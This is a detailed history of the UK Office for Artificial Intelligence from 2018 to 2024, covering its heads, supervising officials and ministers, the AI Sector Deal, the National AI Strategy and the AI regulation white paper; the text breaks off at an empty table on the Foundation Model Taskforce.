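# Who led the UK Office for Artificial Intelligence: its heads and ministers, 2018 to 2024, and who inherited the work

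## What the Office for AI was and whom it answered to

The Office for Artificial Intelligence (the Office for AI, or the Office) was a small unit of British civil servants that ran national AI policy from 2018 until the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) absorbed it. For most of that time the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) shared responsibility for it with the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS). The Office's best-known heads were Sana Khareghani and, later, Sam Cannicott, but other officials used the same title or a similar one. Between 2018 and July 2024, thirteen people served as secretary of state, the cabinet minister in charge, across its departments. Who led the Office at a given time depends on what each of these posts could decide.

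### Why the government set it up

In October 2017 Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, who was Facebook's vice president of AI by the following spring, published a review for the government on how to grow the British AI industry. By the end of January 2018 DCMS and BEIS were looking for someone to run a joint office, UKAuthority reported in *Departments search for deputy director to coordinate work and design Grand Challenge*. The post came with a two-year contract and a salary of £65,000 to £80,000. The new head would set up the team, design the AI and Data Grand Challenge and lead delivery of the AI Sector Deal. Candidates needed experience of the technology sector but did not have to be experts in AI. The job appears to have been to carry out a programme, with little sign that its holder would set national policy.

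Under the AI Sector Deal, government, companies and universities committed money and actions to growing the British AI industry. The AI and Data Grand Challenge, one of four in the government's 2017 Industrial Strategy, had the broader aim of putting the country at the front of AI and the data economy.

Ministers published the UK government's *AI Sector Deal* on 26 April 2018. It was worth up to £0.95 billion, with a further £250 million for connected and autonomous vehicles. Up to £603 million of the main sum was newly allocated, and up to £342 million, more than a third, came from existing budgets. In a statement from the UK government (2018) that day, Margot James, the digital minister, spoke of "almost £1billion". A year later the official figure was £1 billion.

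The Deal's text described the Office as a "delivery body" that would work with a council of outside experts to create and deliver an AI strategy. Later in 2018, *Margot James speech at the Government Innovation Conference* described a larger role for it, as "a central hub of policy expertise in AI across government". The Office therefore had two different jobs from its first year, delivering a list of funded promises and advising the whole of government.

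The Office's published mission also changed. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (July 2019) described it as responsible for overseeing the Grand Challenge. A later brochure, the Office's *Showcasing Artificial Intelligence in the United Kingdom*, described it as overseeing the National AI Strategy instead. Both documents follow this with the same sentences on "responsible and innovative uptake" of AI. The brochure's acknowledgements list the Office's staff by name, with Khareghani first, which gives some idea of the Office's size.

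### The chain of command

The head of the Office was a deputy director, the lowest of the four main grades in the senior civil service. The higher grades are director, director general and permanent secretary, who runs a department. *Sana Khareghani*, a speaker biography from the London technology festival CogX, gives Khareghani's title as "Deputy Director, Head of Office for AI". Cannicott led the Office at the same grade, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Sam Cannicott*.

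Two directors, one in each parent department, were above the head of the Office. Rannia Leontaridi, the director for business growth, covered the BEIS side, and Gila Sacks covered the DCMS side. Sacks had been DCMS's director for digital and tech policy since May 2017, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Gila Sacks*. The agenda in Westminster eForum's *The UK’s artificial intelligence sector* (2019) confirms her connection with the Office by listing both women as speakers with "and Office for Artificial Intelligence" at the end of their job titles. The Office was only part of each director's job. Sacks, for instance, also dealt with digital skills and support for the technology sector.

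The next most senior official was a director general. Susannah Storey held that post at DCMS in June 2020, when she introduced herself to the AI Council (2020), the Office's panel of outside advisers. The officials answered to junior ministers, who were each responsible for part of a department's work, and then to the two secretaries of state.

Nearly all of these posts changed hands in early 2020. A reshuffle in February replaced both secretaries of state and brought in new junior ministers, Caroline Dinenage at DCMS and Amanda Solloway at BEIS. Gemma Peck took over Leontaridi's post in March, according to Quantum.Tech's event biography, *Gemma Peck*. In May Sacks left for NHS Test and Trace, the pandemic contact-tracing service, and Lorna Gratton succeeded her. Khareghani stayed, but within about three months she had new directors and new ministers in both departments.

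### What an official could decide

By convention, British civil servants act in the name of ministers, and ministers answer to Parliament for the result. A deputy director can decide how to carry out what ministers have already agreed, but new policy positions, large new spending commitments and bills go to a minister for decision.

Khareghani's first tasks were those of an official. When she was appointed, Research Professional News reported that she would draw up an implementation plan for each part of the Sector Deal and decide how to measure progress. Ministers had made the Deal's promises. Greg Clark for BEIS and Matt Hancock for DCMS had signed its foreword, and junior ministers presented it to Parliament, where Lord Ashton of Hyde repeated James's statement to the Lords (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th April 2018* (2018) has the text).

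The division is clearest in the AI Council's terms of reference. The two secretaries of state approved the document and invited the chair, then joined the chair in inviting the members. Officials from the Office arranged and minuted the meetings, advised on the year's priorities and reviewed the membership with the chair. If the Council made a recommendation, the departments had to respond at the next meeting. Officials could therefore do much to shape what the Council discussed, but could not appoint anyone to it.

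A hearing in October 2020 showed the same division between minister and official. Lord Hollick asked whether the ethical development of AI needed a statutory framework. Dinenage, for the government, said existing legal instruments were "sufficient for now", according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020). Lord Clement-Jones then asked whether there were early candidates for new regulation. Gratton, the DCMS director, whose job was to explain policy and not to announce new policy, said she had no "specific thoughts on that". She described the existing approach, which left each sector's regulator to work out what its sector needed.

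The Office had two parent departments, and so two sets of ministers to consult. Solloway told the committee that she had asked for a grid because she "was not quite sure where everything sat". The grid listed central AI policy under the Office, and the use of AI inside government under the Government Digital Service and the Cabinet Office. Dinenage defended this division, arguing that if one minister in one department owned AI, the other departments might "slightly disengage". Clement-Jones called this the most sophisticated argument against a single AI minister he had yet heard. It is a fair argument about departments' incentives, but it leaves open who settles a disagreement between two ministers of similar rank. In March 2023 the government chose a single minister instead, making Viscount Camrose minister for AI and intellectual property.

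### Why both Khareghani and Leontaridi appear as "head"

Khareghani ran the Office from day to day, and Leontaridi was the more senior official who answered for it inside BEIS. Both could loosely be called its head. CogX's *Dr. Rannia Leontaridi OBE, FRSA* calls her co-director in the title and "the head" in the text below. The second description deserves little weight because the sentence containing it looks like a pasting error. After the Office's name, it runs straight on into the Office's standard account of itself, which gives the sentence a second main verb.

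Clement-Jones also used titles loosely at the parliamentary hearing in October 2020, when he addressed Gratton as "co-head" of the Office. She was standing in for Khareghani, who was ill, and did not correct Clement-Jones. Gratton had inherited Sacks's directorate, so "co-head" fits her as one of the two directors, but it does not mean she held Khareghani's job.

Government papers distinguished the posts more carefully. The 2019 progress report calls Leontaridi a director "at BEIS and the Office for AI". AI Council minutes from 2021 refer to a "Head of the Office for AI" and a deputy head for strategy. "Head" is best used for the deputy director in charge of the unit, and "director" or "co-director" for the two people above that post.

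Even so, the titles do not always identify a single head. Nobody has the title of head in the minutes of a September 2022 meeting of the AI Council (2022), held after Khareghani had left. The officials present included Peck, a director whose title still mentioned the Office; Lizzie Greenhalgh, "Deputy Director for the Office for AI"; and Jill Carman, deputy head.

### The AI Council and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

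The same plans also produced two bodies that were separate from the Office. The AI Council was a committee of outside experts who served in a personal and voluntary capacity. Its chair was Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of CognitionX, the company behind CogX. Members came from universities and from employers such as the BBC, Mastercard, Microsoft and Ocado. According to its minutes (AI Council, 2019), the Council chose data, skills and public perception as its themes at a meeting on 9 September 2019 attended by Sacks, Leontaridi and Khareghani. The Council last met on 21 June 2023.

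The Council ended up with less authority than the Sector Deal had offered it. In April 2018 ministers wrote that it would "drive action" and "oversee implementation of the deal". The later terms of reference listed advice, dialogue, shared expertise and watching for new technology, and overseeing the work had become the Office's task. Goldstaub therefore chaired the Office's advisers but had no authority over its staff. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had a separate role as an adviser to the Office itself, announced in the UK government's *World-leading expert Demis Hassabis to advise new Government Office for Artificial Intelligence*.

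The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation advised the government and regulators on the safe and ethical use of data and AI. It had its own chair, Roger Taylor, and its own staff. In *Jeremy Wright speaking at the AI Summit*, Wright called it an advisory body and cited its reviews of online targeting and of bias in algorithms as examples of its work. People did move between the Centre and the Office. The minutes of the Centre's *Hybrid Advisory Board Meeting* (2021) list Cannicott among its staff in October 2021, before he came to lead the Office.

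### Who held the posts, 2018 to 2024

The table gives terms to the month. The last column gives a date on which, according to a government or parliamentary document, the person was in post or, in Khareghani's case, was one of the Office's officials. A dash means no such date is given. Several of these dates come from attendance lists, including AI Council lists for Alok Sharma (2020) and Chloe Smith (2023). Kwasi Kwarteng's date comes from a BEIS press release that UKPOL reposted. Smith stood in at DSIT while Michelle Donelan was on maternity leave.

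No official source confirms when either head started or finished. Khareghani represented the Office at a meeting in September 2021 but does not appear in the AI Council (2022) minutes for 28 April. Cannicott's profile, which dates from soon after the government published its AI regulation white paper in March 2023, does not include the date he took over.

The junior ministers responsible for AI are harder to identify than the secretaries of state. At BEIS, only Solloway clearly held the AI brief. At DCMS, the brief overlapped with data. John Whittingdale, the minister for media and data, attended the AI Council in September 2020 (AI Council, 2020), but Dinenage spoke for the department on AI a month later. The table gives each junior minister's whole time in post, so some terms overlap. Matt Warman stayed at DCMS after Dinenage arrived, and Paul Scully stayed at DSIT after Camrose took on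 AI in March 2023.

| Post | Name | Term | In post on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the Office | Sana Khareghani | May 2018 to April 2022 (both unconfirmed) | 9 September 2021 |
| Head of the Office | Sam Cannicott | By mid-2023 (unconfirmed); end date unknown | – |
| Secretary of state, DCMS | Matt Hancock | January to July 2018 | 26 April 2018 |
| Secretary of state, DCMS | Jeremy Wright | July 2018 to July 2019 | June 2019 |
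| Secretary of state, DCMS | Nicky Morgan | July 2019 to February 2020 | – |
| Secretary of state, DCMS | Oliver Dowden | February 2020 to September 2021 | – |
| Secretary of state, DCMS | Nadine Dorries | September 2021 to September 2022 | – |
| Secretary of state, DCMS | Michelle Donelan | September 2022 to February 2023 | – |
| Secretary of state, BEIS | Greg Clark | July 2016 to July 2019 | 26 April 2018 |
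| Secretary of state, BEIS | Andrea Leadsom | July 2019 to February 2020 | – |
| Secretary of state, BEIS | Alok Sharma | February 2020 to January 2021 | 3 December 2020 |
| Secretary of state, BEIS | Kwasi Kwarteng | January 2021 to September 2022 | 2 September 2022 |
| Secretary of state, BEIS | Jacob Rees-Mogg | September to October 2022 | – |
| Secretary of state, BEIS | Grant Shapps | October 2022 to February 2023 | – |
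| Secretary of state, DSIT | Michelle Donelan | February 2023 to July 2024 | – |
| Secretary of state, DSIT (cover) | Chloe Smith | April to July 2023 | 21 June 2023 |
| Junior minister, DCMS | Margot James | January 2018 to July 2019 | 26 April 2018 |
| Junior minister, DCMS | Matt Warman | July 2019 to September 2021 | 9 September 2019 |
| Junior minister, DCMS | Caroline Dinenage | February 2020 to September 2021 | 14 October 2020 |
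| Junior minister, BEIS | Amanda Solloway | February 2020 to September 2021 | 14 October 2020 |
| Junior minister, DCMS | Chris Philp | September 2021 to July 2022 | – |
| Junior minister, DCMS | Damian Collins | July to October 2022 | – |
| Junior minister, DCMS, then DSIT | Paul Scully | October 2022 to November 2023 | – |
| Junior minister, DSIT | Viscount Camrose | March 2023 to July 2024 | 26 April 2023 |

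## Sana Khareghani and the National AI Strategy, 2018 to 2022

The government appointed Sana Khareghani to head the Office in May 2018, a few weeks after ministers published the AI Sector Deal. She was a computer scientist and already a civil servant, according to Research Professional News' *Computer scientist to lead government's AI office* (2018). She had earlier worked as a software engineer in large companies and start-ups, and as a management consultant. According to CogX, she also advised senior officials across North America, Europe and the Middle East, and has an MBA from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her mostly technical and commercial background suited her first task, which was to plan and measure the Deal's delivery.

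### What the Sector Deal delivered

The clearest targets were for universities. In April 2018 the UK government promised 200 additional PhDs a year in AI and related subjects by 2020–21, rising to at least 1,000 government-backed places at any one time by 2025. It also wanted 200 places on an industry-funded master's programme. In February 2019 it announced 16 centres for doctoral training, with up to £100 million in funding and a goal of 1,000 new PhDs over five years. The government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021) lists this package again. The five-year goal works out at 200 PhDs a year, which matches the first target on paper. The 2025 target is harder to judge because it was for 1,000 places at any one time, and the new PhDs were spread over five years.

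The master's programme grew slowly. Its first students began in October 2019. Amanda Solloway (2020), the junior minister at BEIS, told the House of Lords that it had created over 70 places by August 2020, about a third of the target. In 2021 the government named 18 companies that had paid for places or offered work placements, but gave no total. A separate, much larger scheme offered graduates of other subjects up to 2,500 places on AI and data science conversion courses from autumn 2020, with up to 1,000 scholarships for people from underrepresented groups.

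The government also put £46 million into Turing AI Fellowships to attract and keep leading researchers. There were 25 fellows by March 2022, according to *International collaboration on AI and data governance*, a speech by the technology minister, Chris Philp.

The Office was more directly responsible for public-sector guidance than for the university places, which other bodies mostly funded and ran. In 2019 the Office and the Government Digital Service produced a guide to using AI in public services. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, wrote the part on ethics and safety. Solloway called it the first guidance of its kind in the world and noted that the Committee on Standards in Public Life wanted government to promote it "extensively". The Office also sent an official to the World Economic Forum's centre in San Francisco to help write guidelines on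 buying AI systems, and published a British version in June 2020.

A data trust is an independent body that decides who may use data on behalf of the organisations that hold it. Hall and Pesenti had made data trusts their main recommendation, and the Office and the funding agency Innovate UK paid for three pilots, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in Greenwich. The project's lawyers then concluded that trust law was the wrong legal structure for data trusts and suggested companies or contracts instead.

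All this shows activity on most of what ministers had promised, but it is weaker evidence of results. The government's 2021 list consists mostly of funding and schemes it had announced, with few figures for how many people had started or finished a course. It also includes large projects in which the Office's role is unclear, such as a £210 million computing centre in north-west England that IBM helped to fund. If Khareghani's team did settle on a way of measuring progress in 2018, the list shows little sign of it.

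### The £1 billion in Khareghani's biographies

Responsible AI UK, a research programme where Khareghani later led work on AI policy, credits her in *Professor Sana Khareghani* with leading the team "to publish the UK's National AI Strategy and invest £1billion" in British AI. The sum matches the Sector Deal's, much of which was not government money. In its press release, the UK government (2018) counted almost £300 million of private investment and more than £300 million of newly allocated public funding, about a third of the £1 billion. The two amounts make up nearly all of the Deal's new money, which came from government, industry and academia, according to UKAuthority's *New document highlights £1 billion funding to promote development of artificial intelligence*.

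Khareghani ran the unit responsible for delivering a package of nearly £1 billion in public and private commitments. She did not decide the amount, which ministers had announced before she had the job. In 2019 Jeremy Wright, then digital secretary, described the package as around a billion pounds of "support" that included contributions from industry and academia.

### The Lords' report and the government's reply

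The most thorough outside assessment came from the House of Lords, where a select committee had published a report on AI in 2018. In January 2020 the Lords Liaison Committee, which follows up other committees' work, asked the government what it had done since. Solloway replied on 14 August, blaming the pandemic for the delay, and described the Office's role as coordinating "AI policy thinking across Government". She wrote that the AI Council had met formally only once, although in the same letter she mentioned a further meeting in March 2020. After that meeting the Council turned to helping with the pandemic, and its working groups paused.

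The committee published its conclusions on 18 December 2020. In UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the original inquiry, credited the government with setting up a range of advisory bodies but criticised its coordination, which he said "must start at the top". The committee wanted a Cabinet committee on AI, with a five-year national strategy as its first task. It also asked for a chief data officer, national standards for ethical AI and a training course for regulators.

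This criticism was mainly of the arrangements above Khareghani's unit, which no deputy director could change. The committee's position on regulation was closer to the government's than its tone suggests. It concluded that cross-sector rules could not yet deal with the problems AI raised, and that each sector's regulator was better placed to find the gaps.

Ministers replied on 22 February 2021 in the *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, signed by Solloway and Caroline Dinenage, her counterpart at DCMS. They defended the division of AI policy between departments and did not agree to a Cabinet committee. They said the government was "currently considering" a national strategy. The Lords had wanted the Office to monitor how many regulators took up the training. Ministers said only that a course might follow, and that regulators would report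 on uptake to a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations.

The law firm Slaughter and May titled its commentary on the reply *UK Government non-committal on Select Committee's recommendations regarding AI strategy*. That was a reasonable reading in early 2021, but the government published a strategy seven months later. Like the Lords, the AI Council had asked for one, making it the central request of its January 2021 roadmap, and ministers thanked the Council when the strategy appeared.

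### Who drafted the strategy and who launched it

Ministers were still considering the idea in late February, so most of the drafting probably took place between then and September. Oliver Dowden was secretary of state at DCMS throughout that period and Kwasi Kwarteng at BEIS, with Dinenage and Solloway among their junior ministers. In a mid-September reshuffle, Nadine Dorries replaced Dowden and Philp became technology minister. The government published the strategy on 22 September with forewords by Dorries and Kwarteng, and Philp launched it at the AI Summit in London.

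Philp told the audience that he had been in the job since "last week". He said the Office had "led on developing the Strategy" and had spoken to hundreds of organisations and individuals (*Minister Chris Philp's speech at the AI Summit*, 2021). Neither he nor Dorries can have influenced the text much beyond final approval and the foreword. Dowden was in charge of DCMS while officials wrote it, though the dates alone do not show how far he shaped it. Kwarteng was the only secretary of state in post for both the drafting and the launch.

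Khareghani was also there for both. Her claim to have led the team that published the strategy is much stronger than her claim about £1 billion.

Philp gave a different spending figure that day, saying the government had invested £2.3 billion in AI over seven years. His examples included £250 million for AI in the health service and another £250 million for connected and autonomous vehicles. That period began before the Office existed, so the figure cannot confirm the £1 billion.

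### What the strategy promised

In the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), ministers set out a ten-year plan with three "pillars":

- investing in what AI research and business need over the long term, meaning skilled people, data, computing power and finance
- spreading the use of AI to every sector and region
- developing rules for AI that encourage innovation and protect the public

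Each pillar had actions for the next three months, the next six to twelve months, and later. The first group included a consultation on copyright and patents and a defence AI strategy. The second included a review of the country's computing capacity, new visa routes and the white paper on regulation. The third included a national research programme and a review of semiconductor supply chains. AI safety was a small part of the plan. The government said it would set up ways to spot future risks and work with defence and security experts on how to "mitigate catastrophic risks".

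Other bodies had to do much of this. For example, the Ministry of Defence was responsible for the defence strategy, and the Intellectual Property Office for the copyright consultation. The Office appears only once in the summary of actions, for a joint programme with UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, to bring AI into sectors that made little use of it. Khareghani's team wrote a plan for the whole of government but gained no authority over the departments that would carry it out.

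The Office was responsible for tracking the strategy's progress. Ministers told Parliament in a written statement, DCMS's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021), that the Office would publish "an execution and monitoring plan". The industry body techUK expected the plan to follow the autumn Spending Review and to include the level of investment (*UK National AI Strategy launched today*, 2021). The strategy therefore came out before the government had settled how much to spend on it.

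Progress over the next eight months was uneven. The table compares the original deadlines with what Philp said in speeches in March 2022 and what Lord Parkinson, speaking for the government, told the Lords on 25 May, as recorded in Hansard's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022).

| Commitment | Deadline set in September 2021 | Position in March to May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap for AI assurance (ways of checking that AI systems can be trusted) | Within 3 months | Published |
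| Defence AI strategy | Within 3 months | Expected in summer 2022 |
| Visa routes for skilled workers | 6 to 12 months | Expected in spring 2022 |
| Pilot of an AI Standards Hub | 6 to 12 months | Announced, with the Alan Turing Institute to lead the Hub |
| White paper on AI regulation | 6 to 12 months | Expected "later this year" |
| Detailed plan for the strategy's first stage | By the end of 2021 | Parkinson promised an update in a "forthcoming AI action plan" |

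techUK reported that the white paper would appear in early 2022, and Philp said at the launch that it would come in "the next few months". The strategy's list of actions gave a deadline of September 2022. The government missed all of these dates. It published a shorter paper on regulation in July 2022 and the white paper itself in March 2023.

### Philp on regulation, scholarships and international work

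In his first speech, Philp said the government would keep intervention "to a minimum", generally using existing structures, and would act against public harm "where there is evidence it exists". The National AI Strategy, which he was launching, was more open on the question. techUK noted that the strategy questioned whether leaving AI to each sector's regulator was adequate and raised the possibility of rules across all sectors. techUK thought regulation aimed at a particular technology "undesirable and impractical".

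In a March 2022 speech at Digital City Festival, Philp, the Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy, promised a "light touch" approach to digital regulation. He argued that the European Union had driven work on genetically modified organisms to the United States by over-regulating it, and that Britain could now avoid the same mistake with data and AI. In the same speech, however, he backed stronger competition rules for digital markets and the Online Safety Bill, including a new duty on the largest platforms to protect users from scam adverts.

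The evidence suggests that the light-touch policy began before Philp arrived. Dinenage had told the Lords in October 2020 that existing law was sufficient for the time being, and the Lords committee had preferred sector regulators that December. Philp added the comparison with Europe and a more openly deregulatory tone. In May 2022 Parkinson still described the choice as open, saying the government was considering whether it needed "a set of cross-cutting principles".

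On skills, Philp mostly presented decisions that the Treasury had already announced. In autumn 2021, according to Parkinson, the chancellor had promised 2,000 more scholarships for AI conversion courses, and in the 2022 Spring Statement he promised a further 1,000 PhD places. In his Manchester speech, Philp called the scholarships "2,000 Masters conversion courses", which makes it sound as if the scheme provided 2,000 courses rather than scholarships for 2,000 students. He also opened a second call for Turing fellowships for world-leading researchers, with up to £20 million available over two rounds.

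Philp's international work centred on the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments and experts that Britain had helped to found before he took office. He attended its ministerial meeting in Paris in November 2021. The following March, he presented two data research projects that Britain had supported with £1 million. One studied how data trusts could help with climate problems. The other worked with 12 partner organisations from low- and middle-income countries to study "data justice", or how data collection affects people at risk of marginalisation. The Office had also sent an official to help set up the Partnership's centre in Montreal.

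Philp left the post in July 2022, before the government had published its proposals on regulation. Khareghani had gone by then too.

### Departure for EscherCloud

Khareghani left the civil service on 29 April 2022 and became chief strategy officer of EscherCloud, a cloud computing company, on 9 May. Both dates come from the list of job moves that DCMS published under the rules for officials taking outside work. The department approved the move with conditions:

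- During her notice period it kept her away from decisions, data and computer systems connected with the AI white paper.
- For six months from 1 May 2022 she could not work with the government on AI or discuss DCMS policy with its staff.
- For twelve months she had to tell a DCMS director, Blake Bower, about any work that might conflict with what she had done there.
- She could not share privileged information from her time at the department.

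The department said the first condition was meant to reduce the risk that people would think EscherCloud had gained an advantage over competitors from access to unpublished policy. It did not accuse Khareghani of wrongdoing. The condition may explain why she is not on the attendance list for the AI Council's meeting on 28 April, the day before she left.

It also limits how much of the white paper one can attribute to her. She headed the Office when the government promised the paper and during the early work on it, but she lost access to it some time in spring 2022, about a year before publication.

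### Khareghani's later views

Khareghani later became a professor of practice at King's College London. Her fullest signed statement on AI governance from this period is *Reimagining AI Futures*, an article she wrote for the college after the release of ChatGPT. She writes that developers should ask "Does the world need this?" before they design a model, and should build in fairness, accountability and transparency from the start, including in how they collect data. Her example is a system for sorting job applications, which will repeat past discrimination against women unless its designers correct for it.

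Some of this is close to what the Office produced while she ran it. The 2019 guide had already asked public bodies to think about harm at the design stage. The strategy warned that unrepresentative data could entrench bias, and it treated public trust as a condition for success. Khareghani likewise argues that people will not adopt AI unless they understand it and believe it is safe. Her concern for the Global South, where she fears that uneven funding and missing data will cause most people's problems to be overlooked, also resembles the research that Philp presented in March 2022.

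Khareghani differs from ministers mainly in emphasis. They wanted to make Britain a "global AI superpower" and wrote about AI mainly as a source of growth. She gives more weight to reasons for restraint, including the carbon emissions of large models, and thinks the scale of a system should fit the problem it is meant to solve. She also says that government, industry and AI experts have not included civil society enough. Yet she does not call for a new AI law or a single regulator, and she describes government as already "shaping regulation" for responsible AI. On the white paper's central question, whether existing regulators could manage AI without new legislation, the article does not contradict the policy she had worked on. As a civil servant she could not have criticised that policy in public, so the change in emphasis may be due more to her new freedom to speak than to a change of mind.

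## Sam Cannicott, changing ministers and the AI regulation white paper, 2022 to 2024

When Khareghani left in April 2022, officials were already working on how to regulate AI. The government published a short paper of proposals in July 2022, expanded it into a white paper in March 2023 and replied to the public's comments in February 2024. Sam Cannicott took over the Office partway through this work, and by the end of it the Office had lost its separate name.

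### Who ran the Office after April 2022

Profiles from the OECD and Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy list Cannicott as head of the Office. He had been deputy director of projects at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Before that he worked in the New Zealand civil service, where he led a programme asking citizens how they wanted government to use and share data about them.

Cannicott did not directly succeed Khareghani. Minutes from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2022) list him among its staff on 25 October 2022, six months after she left. The minutes of its next board meeting, on 7 March 2023, name another deputy director but not him. He attended the board on 20 June 2023 as a representative of the Office. His Cambridge profile suggests he was in post by spring 2023, but his exact start date is unknown.

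No published minutes name an acting head for the months in between. The most likely person is Lizzie Greenhalgh, who was deputy director for digital regulation and AI at DCMS. On 28 April 2022 she and the head of AI governance briefed the AI Council on the coming white paper. She briefed the council again in September as deputy director for the Office. She may have been standing in for Khareghani or doing a parallel job at the same grade. The Office also had a deputy head throughout, Nick Swanson in January 2022 and Jill Carman by September.

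Blake Bower, the DCMS director for digital and technology policy, was above them. He had worked on trade deals at BEIS. WIG's *The National AI Strategy, One Year On* (2022), a webinar notice, calls him co-director of the Office. He was also responsible for the government's digital strategy, competition in digital markets and relations with the technology sector. He moved to DSIT with the work and was a director there by April 2023. He joined IBM in 2024, according to the company's *Blake Bower*.

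Bower and Greenhalgh therefore worked on AI regulation before, during and after the gap between heads. Cannicott cannot have led the work on the July 2022 paper, because he was still at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation three months after it came out.

### The July 2022 paper

The government published its first proposals on 18 July 2022, eleven days after Boris Johnson announced that he would resign as prime minister. Nadine Dorries, still secretary of state at DCMS, was the only minister to sign the foreword to the version presented to Parliament, whereas Kwasi Kwarteng had co-signed the National AI Strategy for BEIS. Damian Collins presented the paper publicly, but he had replaced Philp less than three weeks earlier and can have had little influence on the text. In the government's *UK sets out proposals for new AI rulebook to unleash innovation*, he promised clarity for businesses,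 confidence for investors and a "flexible approach".

DCMS's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) starts from the view that government should regulate the uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone. A chatbot that recommends films and one that gives medical advice may run on the same model, but the second can do far more harm. The paper therefore rejected a single AI regulator and a fixed list of high-risk uses. It also declined to define AI in detail, as the European Union was doing in its draft law. Instead it described two features that cause trouble for existing rules:

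- **Adaptiveness.** A system learns patterns from data, so people may be unable to explain why it produced a given result.
- **Autonomy.** A system can act without a person's continuing control, so it may be unclear who is responsible.

Existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, would apply six principles within their own sectors. For fairness, for example, each regulator would decide what the word meant in its field and when it mattered, and then set requirements for the firms it oversaw. Ministers wanted regulators to try guidance and voluntary measures first. The principles had no legal force of their own, so a regulator could compel a firm to act only under its existing powers.

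The paper gave the example of a start-up that uses a large language model to automate customer service and wants to offer legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. Several regulators would have an interest in the company and would issue guidance, jointly or in coordination, on matters such as licences, technical standards and whether a named person had to take responsibility.

DCMS acknowledged weaknesses in this plan. Regulators' responsibilities overlapped in some places and left gaps in others, and their powers differed. The Information Commissioner could fine an organisation for breaking data protection law, for example, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission could not fine one for breaking equality law. Some regulators also lacked staff who understood AI. The department saw no need for legislation at that stage but said it could not rule it out.

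The public had ten weeks to comment. By late September, according to the AI Council, officials had found broad support and three main worries: how regulators would coordinate, whether principles without legal force would have any effect, and how British rules would fit with those of other countries.

### From six principles to five

In July 2022 ministers told Parliament to expect the white paper "later in the year", according to UK Parliament's *A pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022). The white paper appeared in March 2023. By then, Liz Truss and Rishi Sunak had each become prime minister, Michelle Donelan had replaced Dorries, and Collins had left office.

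Sunak had also broken up BEIS in February 2023 and created DSIT, with Donelan as its first secretary of state. The Institute for Government, a think tank, later called this a rare example of a well-planned reorganisation, because it brought related areas of policy together. The change gave the Office one parent department and one secretary of state after nearly five years with two of each. In a privacy notice published on 29 March, the Office for Artificial Intelligence (2023) described itself as a unit within DSIT but said it was still moving there from DCMS, which remained legally responsible for its data.

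The principles themselves changed little, as the table shows. The 2023 wording comes from SCL's *UK government publishes response to AI White Paper* (2024).

| July 2022 | March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Ensure that AI is used safely | Safety, security and robustness |
| Ensure that AI is technically secure and functions as designed | Safety, security and robustness |
| Make sure that AI is appropriately transparent and explainable | Appropriate transparency and explainability |
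| Embed considerations of fairness into AI | Fairness |
| Define legal persons' responsibility for AI governance | Accountability and governance |
| Clarify routes to redress or contestability | Contestability and redress |

Officials had merged the first two principles and shortened the rest. The title of the fifth no longer mentioned a "legal person", meaning a human being or company that the law can hold responsible.

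The more important addition was a central function inside government. Regulation Tomorrow's *Government publishes response to consultation on a pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) describes its job as coordinating, overseeing and evaluating the whole framework. The 2022 paper had said only that the government would look for ways to help regulators work together. The new function addressed the first worry Greenhalgh had reported to the AI Council in September, and she later said it was among the white paper's most popular proposals. The consultation is therefore a more likely cause of the change than Donelan's arrival. The second worry remained because the principles still had no legal force.

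### Donelan, Smith and Camrose

Donelan was responsible for all of DSIT, including science funding, telecoms and online safety. In her *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* (Donelan, 2023), she called the framework proportionate and adaptable and said Britain had only a short time to establish itself as a leader. Dorries had written something similar eight months earlier.

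Viscount Camrose had the narrower brief of AI and intellectual property, as a parliamentary under-secretary, the lowest rank of minister. In April 2023 he told the AI Council (2023) how he planned to put the white paper into practice. He made his views clearest on 28 November, when he appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee with Greenhalgh and Cannicott:

- **Legislation.** He had "no philosophical objection" to it but wanted evidence first. He expected binding requirements on both regulators and companies eventually and gave no timetable.
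- **Copyright.** He wanted AI developers and rights holders to agree a voluntary code. He had hoped to have one by the end of 2023, but both sides had asked for more time. If they could not agree, he would consider other means, possibly including legislation.
- **Open-source models.** He would favour them if AI stopped improving, but he worried about who might obtain much more powerful ones.
- **A British language model.** He saw advantages in the state having its own and wanted to wait a year or so to see what newer models could do.

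Chloe Smith stood in for Donelan from April to July 2023. The consultation on the white paper closed on 21 June. On the same day Smith and Camrose attended the AI Council's last meeting, where Bower said that DSIT would consult individual experts when it needed them. Camrose later told peers that quarterly meetings had slowed the department down. He rejected the suggestion that the Council had failed to keep ministers informed, and said that without it the white paper "would not have been written in that form".

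### The turn to frontier safety

The biggest change of 2023 happened largely outside the white paper. In April, a few weeks after the paper came out, the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. Foundation models are large AI systems that developers can adapt to many tasks, and the most capable are known as frontier models.

The Office helped to set up the Foundation Model Taskforce, and Cannicott's team was working on this, according to the Cambridge profile. The AI Council's April minutes list the taskforce's first head as DSIT's head of digital regulation, without giving a name. That could have been Cannicott, who covered digital regulation, or someone on his team. On 18 June, while Smith was in charge of DSIT, the government announced an outside chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth.

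Its purpose had shifted by then. Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar who studies public procurement, compared the two announcements. The first emphasised national capability and the use of AI in public services, with safety as one aim among several. The second emphasised safety research before an international summit Sunak wanted to host that autumn.

| Body or event | Dates | Who led it | Where it belonged |
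|---|---|---|---|
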